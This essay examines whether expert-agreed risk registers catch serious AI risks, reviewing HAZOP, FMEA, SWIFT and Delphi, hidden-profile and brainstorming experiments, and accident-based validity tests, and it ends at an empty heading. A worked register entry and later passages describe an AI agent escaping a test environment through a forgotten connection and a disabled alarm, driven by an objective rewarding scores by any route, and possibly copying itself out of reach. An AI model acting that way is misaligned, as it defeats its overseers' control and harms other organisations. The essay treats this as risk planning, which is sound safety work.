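# Do Expert-Agreed Risk Registers Stop Serious AI Risks From Being Overlooked?

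## What a risk register is and how experts agree on one

A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong in an organisation, a plant or a technology. Each entry notes the causes, how likely and how severe the outcome would be, the safeguards against it, and who is responsible for managing it. Power stations, hospitals, building firms and oil companies keep such lists. Researchers now compile them for frontier AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository is one example, and in a recent survey 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. The hope is that specialists who follow a set procedure will miss fewer serious risks than they would without one. Testing this requires defining "overlook", because people can overlook a risk in several different ways.

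Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a glossary by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm". An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, a consequence is the outcome of an event, and likelihood is the chance of something happening. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI and treats hazards as one class of risk source. High voltage is a hazard because it can hurt someone by its own nature. An unclear chain of command or a badly specified objective for an AI system is not harmful in itself but still gives rise to risk.

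ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. Ziosi and colleagues prefer safety engineers' definition, which is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

Even safety staff mix these terms up. In *Safety Risk Registers*, Balfe, Leva and colleagues (2014) describe helping an Irish electricity company build a register, and using a short quiz to clarify the terms. For example, smoking is the hazard, the probability of developing lung cancer is the risk, and lung cancer is the consequence.

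### Making a register

Building a risk register starts with deciding its scope. For an AI system, Ziosi and colleagues want the scope to include reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. Balfe and colleagues had trouble deciding whose losses to count. A failed transformer is serious for a power station that can no longer export electricity, but minor for a company that can run another station instead.

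The team then collects candidate hazards from existing lists, incident reports and the experts themselves. Technical hazards are easy to identify because a company already has plenty of data on its equipment. Balfe and colleagues therefore gave the company ten categories to work through, including organisational hazards such as poor training and behavioural ones such as interference with safety mechanisms.

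Experts word the risks they propose differently and define some more broadly than others, so someone has to merge and describe them. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two hazard-finding workshops at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One group recorded that a patient might be unaware of an invitation to the clinic, while the other made a separate entry for each of the two kinds of invitation. Deciding whether that is one hazard or two takes judgement, and the description has to be full enough for a stranger to know what to guard against.

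Experts then score each risk for likelihood and severity, often on scales of one to five. In one of the workshops at the London service, participants scored likelihood from rare to almost certain and severity from none to catastrophic, and a coloured grid converted each pair of scores into green, yellow, amber or red. Such scales involve value judgements. The Irish company's first version put one death on the same level as national press coverage or a loss of more than €20 million.

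Classification sorts the entries into a taxonomy, a scheme of categories. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, distinguish a taxonomy in the strict sense, built from data, from a typology, built from concepts, though most schemes mix the two in practice. The categories are usually meant to cover every risk without overlapping. Sorting can also suggest new risks to consider. Koessler and Schuett cite a grid by Google DeepMind researchers that set technical causes of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) against paths to catastrophe. Two of its six cells were empty because the researchers had found no scenario that fitted them.

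Every entry then needs an owner, which ISO defines as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. Someone must also keep the register up to date. Koessler and Schuett suggest reviewing AI risk taxonomies every three or six months. *Risk Register Implementation and Management*, a case study of an industrial register, lists ownership and keeping the information current among the main practical difficulties.

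### How four methods reach agreement

These steps don't specify how several experts arrive at one answer. Four methods appear repeatedly in the evidence. Three bring the experts together in a room, and the fourth, the Delphi method, keeps them apart.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is used in the process industries. Under the New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), a team of about five to eight people goes through the drawings of a plant one pipe at a time, preferably led by an experienced chair from outside the company. The designer explains what the pipe is for, and the chair then works through a list of guidewords that each suggest a deviation. In the examples in *Risk Analysis of a Fuel Storage Terminal Using HAZOP and FTA*, "no" gives no flow in the line and "inverse" gives return flow. For each deviation,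 the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards would cope. If the team thinks the likelihood and consequences together call for action, it records a "problem" in the minutes and names the person who must define the correction. The agreement therefore rests on the opinion of the people in the room. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* justifies this with an empirical claim, which could be false, that experts from different backgrounds find more problems by working together than by working separately and pooling their results.

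FMEA, failure mode and effects analysis, takes the steps or parts of a system and asks how each can fail. It puts numbers on the answers. In the hospital project that *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* reports, nine team members each scored every failure alone, from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), where a high detection score means that staff would probably not notice the failure in time. They then met to settle the final scores. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number:

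RPN = S × O × D

By convention, corrective action is mandatory when the product of the three scores exceeds 125. A rare but grave failure can fall below that threshold. For example, scores of 10, 2 and 5 give 100, while a moderate failure with scores of 6, 5 and 5 gives 150. Alongside the product, the hospital team used a lookup table that assigns a priority to each combination of scores.

Experts' scores can differ widely before they meet. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that at a UK radiotherapy centre, the experts' separate scores for 17 of 34 failure modes varied by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. At the meeting, the experts agreed final scores for these 17, removed two modes and added four.

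SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, is quicker and looser. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guide, four to eight people brainstorm "what if" questions under headings such as maintenance or operating errors, and consult a checklist only after they run out of ideas. For example, they might ask what happens if the hose ruptures while one ship is fuelling another. The recorder then reads the questions back, and the team discusses the consequences and safeguards. If the team finds the safeguards insufficient, it writes a recommendation.

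In the Delphi method, as Koessler and Schuett describe it, each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may then revise their answers. This usually repeats for two to four rounds, until the panel reaches consensus or people stop changing their minds. The organisers decide what counts as consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies and found that 232 of them defined it as a percentage of the panel in agreement. The most common cut-off was 70%, followed by 80% and then 75%. If 15 of 20 experts call a risk "major", the panel has reached consensus at a cut-off of 70% or 75%, but not at 80%. Some studies also count neighbouring points on the rating scale as agreement, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

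### One entry in full

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett included a model "escaping" into the internet among the worst cases that AI companies could plan for. A developer that runs security tests on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, might enter this risk in its register as follows. The scores are invented and use the London workshop's five-point scales.

| Field | Entry |
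|---|---|
| Scope | Security tests of an unreleased AI agent on the developer's own computers |
| Source | The agent's skill at exploiting software flaws (a hazard); a test objective that rewards a high score by any route (another risk source) |
| Event | The agent gains access to a computer outside the test environment |
| Consequence | Intrusion into another organisation's systems, with loss of data and interrupted service |
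| Existing controls | No network route out of the test environment; an alarm on any attempted connection |
| Rating | Likelihood 3 (possible), severity 4 (major) |
| Category | Loss of control, with a cross-reference to cybersecurity |
| Further action | An independent check of the network isolation before each test |
| Owner | Head of testing infrastructure, with authority to halt any test |
| Next review | Before the next model enters testing, or after any attempted escape |

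The rating applies only to the stated consequence. The same event could also end with the agent copying itself onto machines from which nobody can remove it. That outcome is much less likely and much worse, so it needs its own rating instead of being combined with the first under a single score for "escape". The likelihood score also depends on how far the team trusts the network isolation. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evidence on how well controls work is very limited for AI compared with older industries, so the entry should record that doubt next to the score.

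### Four ways to overlook a risk

A developer could have a register and still overlook the escape.

The simplest way for a register to overlook a risk is to have no entry for it. The collecting step is meant to prevent this, but a narrow scope can exclude risks before collecting begins. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. Seven were dropped because the participants had no time, and three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, so FMEA could not find any hazards in those topics. A session that goes ahead can still miss hazards. The Ministry of Defence warns that SWIFT relies entirely on what the participants know, and will probably miss a weakness if nobody asks about it.

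The escape might also be on the list in the wrong form. If the entry read "a superintelligent system deliberately breaks free of its creators", staff testing an ordinary agent would not connect it to their own work and would have no reason to check the network settings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), gives a current example in goal misspecification, which means giving an AI system an objective that differs from what its makers want. This may be a hazard in itself, or only in a system that is also superintelligent and scheming. According to the paper, it is unclear at present which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. A team has to settle such questions when it merges and describes its candidates.

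A register can list a real risk but rate it too low. One defence is to have experts score risks separately and then discuss their scores, which reveals disagreements. But Balfe and colleagues note that when funding depends on the ratings, each plant has a reason to exaggerate its own risks, which pushes honestly scored risks down the ranking. They recommend clear written guidance for the scales and a review by specialists with a view of the whole company. Revising scores also matters for AI, because a score that was fair for last year's agent may be wrong for this year's.

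A risk register can be accurate and still lead to no action. Balfe and colleagues cite earlier research on registers that become box-ticking exercises when the people who own the entries have no real power over the risks. This is why the owner in the example can halt a test. If the owner could only report problems to a superior, the register would still have a named owner for the risk, but that person couldn't stop the agent.

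### Coverage

The obvious measure of success is coverage, the share of hazards that the register already contained:

coverage = hazards in the reference that the register lists ÷ all hazards in the reference

If a later collection of incidents shows 50 distinct hazards and the register had 40 of them, coverage is 80%. The ideal reference for measuring coverage would be a list of every hazard that exists, but no one has that list. Potts and colleagues say that even in a single clinic, risks "can never be fully known", so they compared methods with each other and with earlier safety work at the service. Any coverage figure is likewise relative to some other source, whether a rival register, a second team or a record of accidents.

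A high coverage figure may mean only that the register and the reference omit the same hazards, as they will if the same sort of people wrote both. Accident records can be biased too. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and so may hold the events that drew the most public attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Matching entries also takes judgement. One of the London workshops listed a failure to notice patients' special requirements, the other listed being unaware of their transport needs, and Potts and colleagues scored this as a partial match. An entry as vague as "the system behaves unexpectedly" would match nearly anything and be of no use. A hazard also counts as covered once it is on the list, even if it is rated low or nobody acts on it.

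### The case for registers

Advocates of risk registers and taxonomies say they reduce blind spots. Koessler and Schuett argue that organisations without a structured approach will probably miss risks. They cite an international standard on risk assessment as support, rather than a comparison of how many risks people found with and without a list. They also acknowledge that a taxonomy takes a great deal of work (one on language models had 23 authors) and will most likely still miss something, so they advise companies to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues worry that a taxonomy can look complete when it is not.

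The argument from common vocabulary is easier to accept. Managers and researchers dealing with a risk together need to mean the same thing by it, and the Irish quiz suggests that they often do not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes the same argument for governments and whole industries, where a comparable classification would let people map risks from one framework to another and prioritize them.

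A register can also serve as an audit trail. Ziosi and colleagues want it to record its scope and assumptions, the methods behind it, and each change between versions. If an agent escapes, an investigator can use this record to find out whether the developer never thought of the risk, described it badly, scored it too low, or gave it to an owner who did nothing. Informal brainstorming leaves much less evidence. The Ministry of Defence lists this among the drawbacks of what-if analysis, which has no formal structure to audit against, so a reviewer will struggle to find what the team missed.

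## When pooling experts finds more hazards and when agreement removes them: theory and group experiments

How much a register covers depends on how many experts contribute and on what the organisers do with a hazard that only one or two experts name. Simple arithmetic separates these two effects.

Suppose that each of n experts independently has a probability p of noticing a particular hazard. One expert misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one expert notices it is therefore:

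1 − (1 − p)^n

If only one expert in ten would notice a hazard (p = 0.1), a panel of twenty has an 88% chance of finding it, which is the basic argument for asking many people. But this assumes that a single mention is enough to put the hazard on the list. If two experts must name it, the chance falls to 61%. If a majority must name it, meaning at least 11 of the 20, the chance falls to less than one in a million.

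| Panel size | One mention is enough | Two mentions needed | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | less than 0.0001% |
| 40 | 99% | 92% | effectively zero |

Adding experts raises the chance in the first two columns and lowers it in the last. If each expert has a 0.7 probability of naming an obvious hazard, a majority of twenty experts will name it 95% of the time. So a majority rule keeps the hazards that most people in the field already had in mind and drops the ones that took a large panel to find.

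Organisers have a reason to set thresholds, because experts also name things that are not hazards. If each of twenty experts has a 5% chance of proposing a particular false alarm, it has a 64% chance of getting onto a list that requires one mention and a 26% chance if the list requires two. A register full of false alarms wastes its owners' time, and they may stop reading it. Still, false alarms are easier to fix than omissions, because a reviewer can delete an entry later but has nothing to review if a hazard was never listed.

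Few panels count unprompted mentions in this way. The organisers of a Delphi study usually collect candidate hazards in the first round and then show everyone the whole list, so experts may recognise a hazard they would never have thought of. Whether it stays on the list then depends on how likely each expert is to accept it. With the common cut-off of 70%, at least 14 of 20 panellists have to agree. If each accepts the hazard with probability 0.8, it passes 91% of the time. At 0.6, it passes 25% of the time. Allowing for the 88% chance that somebody proposed it in the first place, the hazard reaches the final list 80% of the time at the higher acceptance rate and 22% at the lower. What panellists learn about an unfamiliar hazard before they vote can therefore greatly affect whether it is included.

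### Shared blind spots

This result depends heavily on the assumption that experts notice hazards independently. Experts in one field read the same papers and train under the same people, so they may all miss something for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody in the field can see the hazard, and that otherwise each expert notices it with probability 1/6. Each expert still notices it one time in ten on average, so testing experts one at a time would not reveal any difference from the earlier case. But twenty experts now find it only 58% of the time instead of 88%, and adding more experts cannot raise that above 60%.

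Changing who is on the panel helps more than enlarging it. If ten of the twenty members are replaced with outsiders who each have only a 5% chance of noticing the hazard, but whose chances don't depend on the field's blind spot, the panel finds it 70% of the time. That is better than any number of insiders could do, even though the outsiders are on average half as good at spotting this hazard as the people they replaced.

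Some hazards can be recognised only by combining facts that different people know, so asking more people separately will not reveal them. Suppose a network engineer knows about a forgotten connection out of a test environment, a researcher knows that the AI agent under test scores higher for reaching outside data, and a security officer knows that the alarm is off for maintenance. None of these facts is alarming by itself. If the three people write separate lists, the combined list will not include the agent escaping through the connection, because p is zero for each of them. They have to discuss what they know, and psychologists have spent forty years studying how well groups do that.

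### What groups do with knowledge that one member holds

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) built a task, now called a hidden profile, in which people can find the right answer only by combining what they know. Students at Miami University met in groups of four, as a mock political caucus, to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

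In 18 groups every member read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each of the four members saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. Together the members still had all the facts, and the researchers had warned them that others in the group might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

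Discussion often made matters worse. Where the researchers had made the individual sheets favour B, 61% of the students preferred him before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. After the discussion, the students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already known, but not significantly more of his bad points, which others in their group could have told them.

Stasser and Titus explain part of this by sampling, which follows the same logic as the formula above, with n now the number of members who know a given fact. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. The other part is advocacy, since people mention what supports the candidate they already like.

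Seven of the 38 groups chose A, and each of them happened to have at least two members who had preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they split the initial support between B and C. These groups chose A no more often than the groups that initially leaned towards B.

The effect has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Decision quality seems to depend most on how much privately held knowledge members share. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time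 on what everybody knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

People can miss the best option even when every fact has been shared. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this with individuals instead of groups. Each participant studied partial information about job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Participants still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they had formed a preference from their partial information and judged the new facts by whether they fitted it. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, discuss this bias alongside two failures of group discussion. Groups dwell on what everyone already knows, and they start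 bargaining over preferences before they have exchanged what they know.

A group's beliefs about its task also affect how well it does. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, while others believed they had too little and would have to make a judgement. When different members held the crucial clues, the groups that thought the case was solvable did better. A panel asked what could go wrong with a new technology is like the groups that thought they had too little evidence, because nobody can tell it that a complete answer exists.

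A caucus can pick only one candidate, but a register can include every hazard that anyone mentions. The bias towards existing preferences should therefore do less damage while a panel is collecting hazards than when it merges, rates and removes them. The sampling problem applies from the beginning, because a hazard that only one engineer knows about and forgets to mention will be missing from the list whatever rule the organisers apply afterwards.

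### Brainstorming alone and together

The University of Auckland claims that experts using HAZOP find more problems together than apart. Psychologists have tested something close to this claim in brainstorming experiments, and found that people came up with fewer ideas together than apart.

Taylor, Berry and Block (1958), in *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?*, gave Yale students problems such as how to attract more European tourists to the United States. Some students worked in groups of four. Others worked alone, and the researchers then combined the ideas of four students at a time, counting an idea once if several of them had it. The groups that worked together averaged about 37 different ideas per problem, while the combined lists from four students working alone averaged about 68.

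Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, traced most of the loss to people having to take turns speaking. They put people in separate rooms and allowed some of them to speak only when nobody else in their group was speaking. These people came up with roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked. While they waited, they forgot ideas or had no chance to develop new ones.

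This counts against beginning a hazard workshop with open discussion, as the what-if sessions in the Ministry of Defence's SWIFT guide do. It counts less against HAZOP as a whole, because the Yale students were not specialists who each knew different facts, and nothing in their task resembled the forgotten connection and the silent alarm. Separate lists should do at least as well as a meeting for any hazard that somebody could think of unaided. For a hazard that depends on combining facts, people have to meet or at least read each other's reasons, and it makes sense to do this after they have made their separate lists.

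The nominal group technique does roughly this. Members write down their answers alone, discuss them, and then give their final answers alone. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes an experiment by Nutt in which groups of experts and groups of consumers used the technique to draw up health plans. The experts' plans were of considerably higher quality, while the consumers' plans were more innovative but unacceptable to the experts. If a panel invites outsiders to cover its blind spots but then lets insiders vote on what stays, it could easily lose the outsiders' ideas.

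### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

The Delphi method was meant to keep the benefit of consulting many people while avoiding the problems of meetings. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists these problems as dominant individuals, talk largely unrelated to the problem being discussed, and pressure to conform. He remarks that how much a person talks has very little to do with how much they know.

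RAND tested the method on students with almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five and answered twenty questions. Each group answered half of them by discussion and half by four rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 23 students answered twenty questions alone, saw the group's median and the middle range of its answers, and then answered again. The group's median improved on 8 questions, got worse on 4 and stayed the same on 8. The students then discussed the questions in twos and threes. After that, their answers were better than at the start on 11 questions and worse on 9, so the discussion cut the net gain from four questions to two.

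These experiments are small, but others have accumulated. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counted the published comparisons. Delphi did better than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. The paper found no consistent sign that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

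Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, exclude two papers from the tally of comparisons with meetings because they did not measure the accuracy of numerical estimates. That leaves three wins, one loss and two ties. They also ran a larger test with 227 students in 44 groups, eleven for each method. Every group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000.

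| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Prediction market (members trade on the answer) | 7.07 |
| Unstructured meeting | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant overall. Delphi was more accurate than the meetings on two questions and never less accurate, and it was the only method that significantly beat the average of its members' initial answers. The students enjoyed talking to each other more. Those in the Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in the result.

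So Delphi seems to give slightly better numerical estimates than a meeting, and probably slightly better ones than an average. This doesn't show that it finds more hazards. Averaging works because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but it can't reveal a hazard that nobody on the panel has thought of. These trials are therefore relevant to how experts score likelihood and severity for a register, but hardly at all to how they collect the hazards.

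Even for scores, averaging does not cancel errors that everyone shares. Dalkey plotted the average error of the groups against the spread of their answers. The error grew with the spread, but it was consistently larger than chance variation around the true answer would produce. Dalkey took the excess to be bias in the answers. Adding more respondents of the same kind would not remove this bias, just as it would not reveal a hazard that they all overlook.

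A median can also hide disagreement that should worry people. Suppose fourteen of twenty experts rate a hazard's severity 2 out of 5, and the other six, who have worked with the hazard, rate it 5. The median is 2. Dalkey raised the possibility that decision-makers should look at the full distribution of answers instead of a single representative figure, which seems clearly right for a risk register.

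### Sackman's attack on the Delphi method

The most hostile assessment of Delphi also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and recommended that companies and governments stop using the conventional method until somebody had validated it. Much of his criticism concerns poor questionnaires, vague questions and panels filled with the organisers' acquaintances. He also objected that Delphi produces "specious consensus", which is the criticism that matters most for risk registers.

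Sackman's argument starts with an experiment from the 1930s by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People who watch it alone give very different estimates of how far it moves, but once they hear each other's estimates, their own converge within a few rounds. Sackman thought that a Delphi panel does much the same. Between rounds, the organisers tell each expert the group's median answer, and the experts move towards it. Sackman pointed to Dalkey's own finding that circulating the medians alone brought people together as effectively as circulating medians and arguments. If the arguments add nothing to the convergence, then convergence is poor evidence that they persuaded anybody.

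The procedure also makes dissent tiring. In many Delphi studies only the people with unusual answers have to justify them, so the quickest way to finish is to give an answer near the middle. Panellists may also answer without thinking very hard. Sackman timed his own replies to a Canadian questionnaire on future communication services and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each.

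According to OBrien, Helmer, a supporter of Delphi, called Sackman's critique "singularly vituperative" and said it rested almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave a whole issue to responses in 1975. Another writer, Twiss, objected that Sackman's conclusions had no empirical support of their own. This is partly fair, since Sackman himself says he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results are unreliable. Helmer accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and asked for more research. OBrien, reviewing the dispute four years later, concluded that the method's validity was still unestablished.

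In Rowe and Wright's later count, Delphi beat simple averages in twelve of sixteen studies. This counters one part of the charge, because Delphi would not have done so if it only made people drift towards an arbitrary middle. Dalkey's data also support that conclusion, since how far people moved between rounds depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the median.

But this reply does not apply very well to hazards. Moving towards the middle usually helps on almanac questions because the person with the strange answer is usually wrong. When only one specialist understands a hazard, that person's strange answer is right, and moving towards the middle removes the hazard from the register or lowers its rating. A method can therefore improve the average answer and still do harm in the very cases for which people build registers. None of these trials separated the two kinds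 of case.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, propose directly measuring when seeing other people's opinions moves someone to a better answer rather than just a more popular one. In their forecasting experiment, the number of other opinions affected how likely people were to change their minds, with more changes for small and large groups than for medium-sized ones, but it had no effect on how much their forecasts improved. Reporting that a panel changed its ratings over three rounds therefore does not show whether the ratings got better.

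The value of a Delphi process depends heavily on the feedback experts receive between rounds. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, argue that in most applications this feedback is so limited that any benefit of anonymity is lost. A panellist who sees only a median can learn that colleagues disagree, but not why. For a hazard that each expert has a 60% chance of accepting, a short written explanation of how the harm would occur is probably the most useful thing the organisers could circulate. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's results suggest that even this will not convince everyone.

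### Organised dissent

Sackman wanted Delphi organisers to reward outliers and prod people who conform. Others have tried to build disagreement into meetings, usually by appointing a devil's advocate to attack whatever the group seems to prefer.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make the decisions harder to carry out. The paper therefore recommends the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other constructively. It adds that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that the facts people hold in common point more firmly to the wrong answer, which is when a group most needs help.

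Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, compared free discussion with a procedure in which members argue for different options. The advocates brought up more of both the information everyone had and the information only one person had. A hazard workshop could quite easily use this procedure by assigning each participant one part of the system and asking for the strongest argument that it will fail.

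Real disagreement seems to help as well. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did better, even when all the favourites were wrong, and better still when one member initially favoured the best candidate. Stasser and Titus saw no such benefit in their 17 groups with split support, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and on how the disagreement arises.

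A devil's advocate can make it easier for somebody to say something unwelcome but cannot supply facts the advocate does not have. An advocate from within a field also shares any blind spot common to the whole field. An internal critic with the same training and assumptions as everyone else would do little about a problem like the groupthink in British pandemic planning. Outside dissenters cost more and are harder to find, but the arithmetic of the mixed panel suggests that they provide most of the gain.

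OBrien collected several studies that bear on whether outsiders know enough to be useful. They compared expert panels with lay ones, and most found surprisingly small differences. In one, 26 experts and 25 housewives answered the same questions about communication services in the home, and their answers differed very little. Another repeated a survey of 58 senior scientists and science administrators, on how technology would change American values, with 192 engineering students and later with 43 sociology students, and found no significant difference either time. But these questions were about social trends, on which perhaps nobody is an expert, so the results give no reason to think that a lay panel could find a flaw in a chemical plant or in an AI system's test environment.

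### From student groups to hazard panels

Nearly all of these experiments used students, and all the ones that measured accuracy used tasks whose answers the researchers already knew, because they could not have scored the groups otherwise. The organisers of a hazard panel have no known answers to check its work against, and may never find out what it missed.

Graefe and Armstrong also deliberately chose questions on which no student would have special information, and they expect structured methods to have a larger advantage where people know different things. They point out that their meetings had no hierarchy, and they would expect meetings to do worse in a company, where a junior engineer may have to contradict the head of a department. Both points suggest that student experiments understate the problems with ordinary meetings of experts.

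Other differences work in the opposite direction. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, notes that laboratory groups usually get more information than people have in real life. Participants in a hidden-profile study also cannot telephone a colleague, look at a drawing or come back next week. And the researchers arrange the facts so that the information everyone shares points to the wrong answer, which happens in real organisations but presumably not in most meetings. The 18% success rate is for groups placed in that situation, so it does not estimate how often a hazard team ends up in it.

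Delphi studies with real experts would be more informative, but according to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, few researchers have tried to validate the method, and those who have often leave out the conditions under which they ran it. Rowe and Wright think that the laboratory versions, which use student panels and give only statistical feedback, may even be an unfair test of the method as its inventors intended it. Dalkey offers a little evidence that results from almanac questions also apply to predictions. He reports that answers to short-term prediction questions spread and converged in much the same way, although he wanted more controlled tests before relying on this.

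The mechanisms in these experiments are more likely to apply to experts than the percentages are. Experts have to wait their turn to speak just as students do, and a fact that one person knows has fewer chances to come up than a fact that ten people know, whatever their qualifications. But a classroom experiment on electing a candidate can't show how many hazards a team of experienced engineers would miss for these reasons. A closer test is to have two expert teams analyse the same real process in parallel and compare their lists, as researchers have done with FMEA in hospitals.

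## Tests of hazard-identification methods in hospitals and process plants

Researchers have tested these methods in two ways. Some give the same process to two teams and compare their lists, which shows how much a list depends on who is on the team. Others take past accidents and check whether a team had listed their causes, or would have. Neither a second team's list nor a set of past accidents covers every hazard, so these tests can show that a team missed something but can't show that its list is complete.

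### Accidents in Finnish process plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven process plants in Finland, and added 18 from an international data bank. They used the descriptions to determine what had contributed to each event, then judged whether a plant-wide analysis would have identified each contributor. They considered HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for possible operator mistakes) and the management oversight and risk tree (which works back from an accident to failures of control and management).

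| Part of the system | Share of contributors the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| Human actions | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All contributors | 0.55 |

The hardest contributors to find were maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of what the process was doing. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management and information problems mostly in general terms. For example, a team might write "inadequate maintenance planning" without identifying the particular pump that someone leaves half assembled. The AI agent's escape in the earlier example had similar causes, because it depended on a connection that everyone had forgotten and an alarm that was switched off for maintenance.

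Suokas and Pyy applied the methods hypothetically, with a description of the accident in front of them, and nobody ran the analyses at the plants. It is easy to believe that a method would have found a cause when you already know what the cause was. Real teams also get tired and run out of time, but they know their own plants better than outside researchers do. Hindsight probably has the larger effect, so 0.55 seems more likely to be too high than too low.

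The share of accidents that would have come as a surprise may be smaller than the 45% implied by this figure, because an accident usually has several contributors and a plant may be able to prevent it by dealing with one of them. If an accident has three contributors and a team has an independent 55% chance of finding each, the team will find at least one 91% of the time. In practice, the contributors to one accident tend to be connected, as when a badly designed display leads an operator to misread the process, so a team that misses one is more likely to miss the others.

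For a doctoral thesis, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas had people independently analyse the same object using HAZOP or work safety analysis, a method for finding the dangers in a job. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises the HAZOP results. In two of three experiments, analysts missed hazards that others found. When Suokas also counted the deviations that could lead to an accident and the permanent dangers of the workplace, analysts found as little as 50% of the total. HAZOP found 89% of what it should have found according to the other methods, but 71% of what turned up in accident reports.

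In one of the experiments, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the search procedures, which are more like rules of thumb than algorithms. For example, the guideword "no" prompts a HAZOP team to consider a pipe with no flow, but the procedure does not ensure that the team thinks of every reason the flow might stop.

This sort of testing has remained rare. In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988), Suokas observed that critics often called safety analyses incomplete and inaccurate, although scientists had hardly evaluated the methods. Suokas proposed standard measures for evaluating them, but eighteen years later Caseley and colleagues knew of no published case in which industry had used those measures.

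### Two teams analysing the same process

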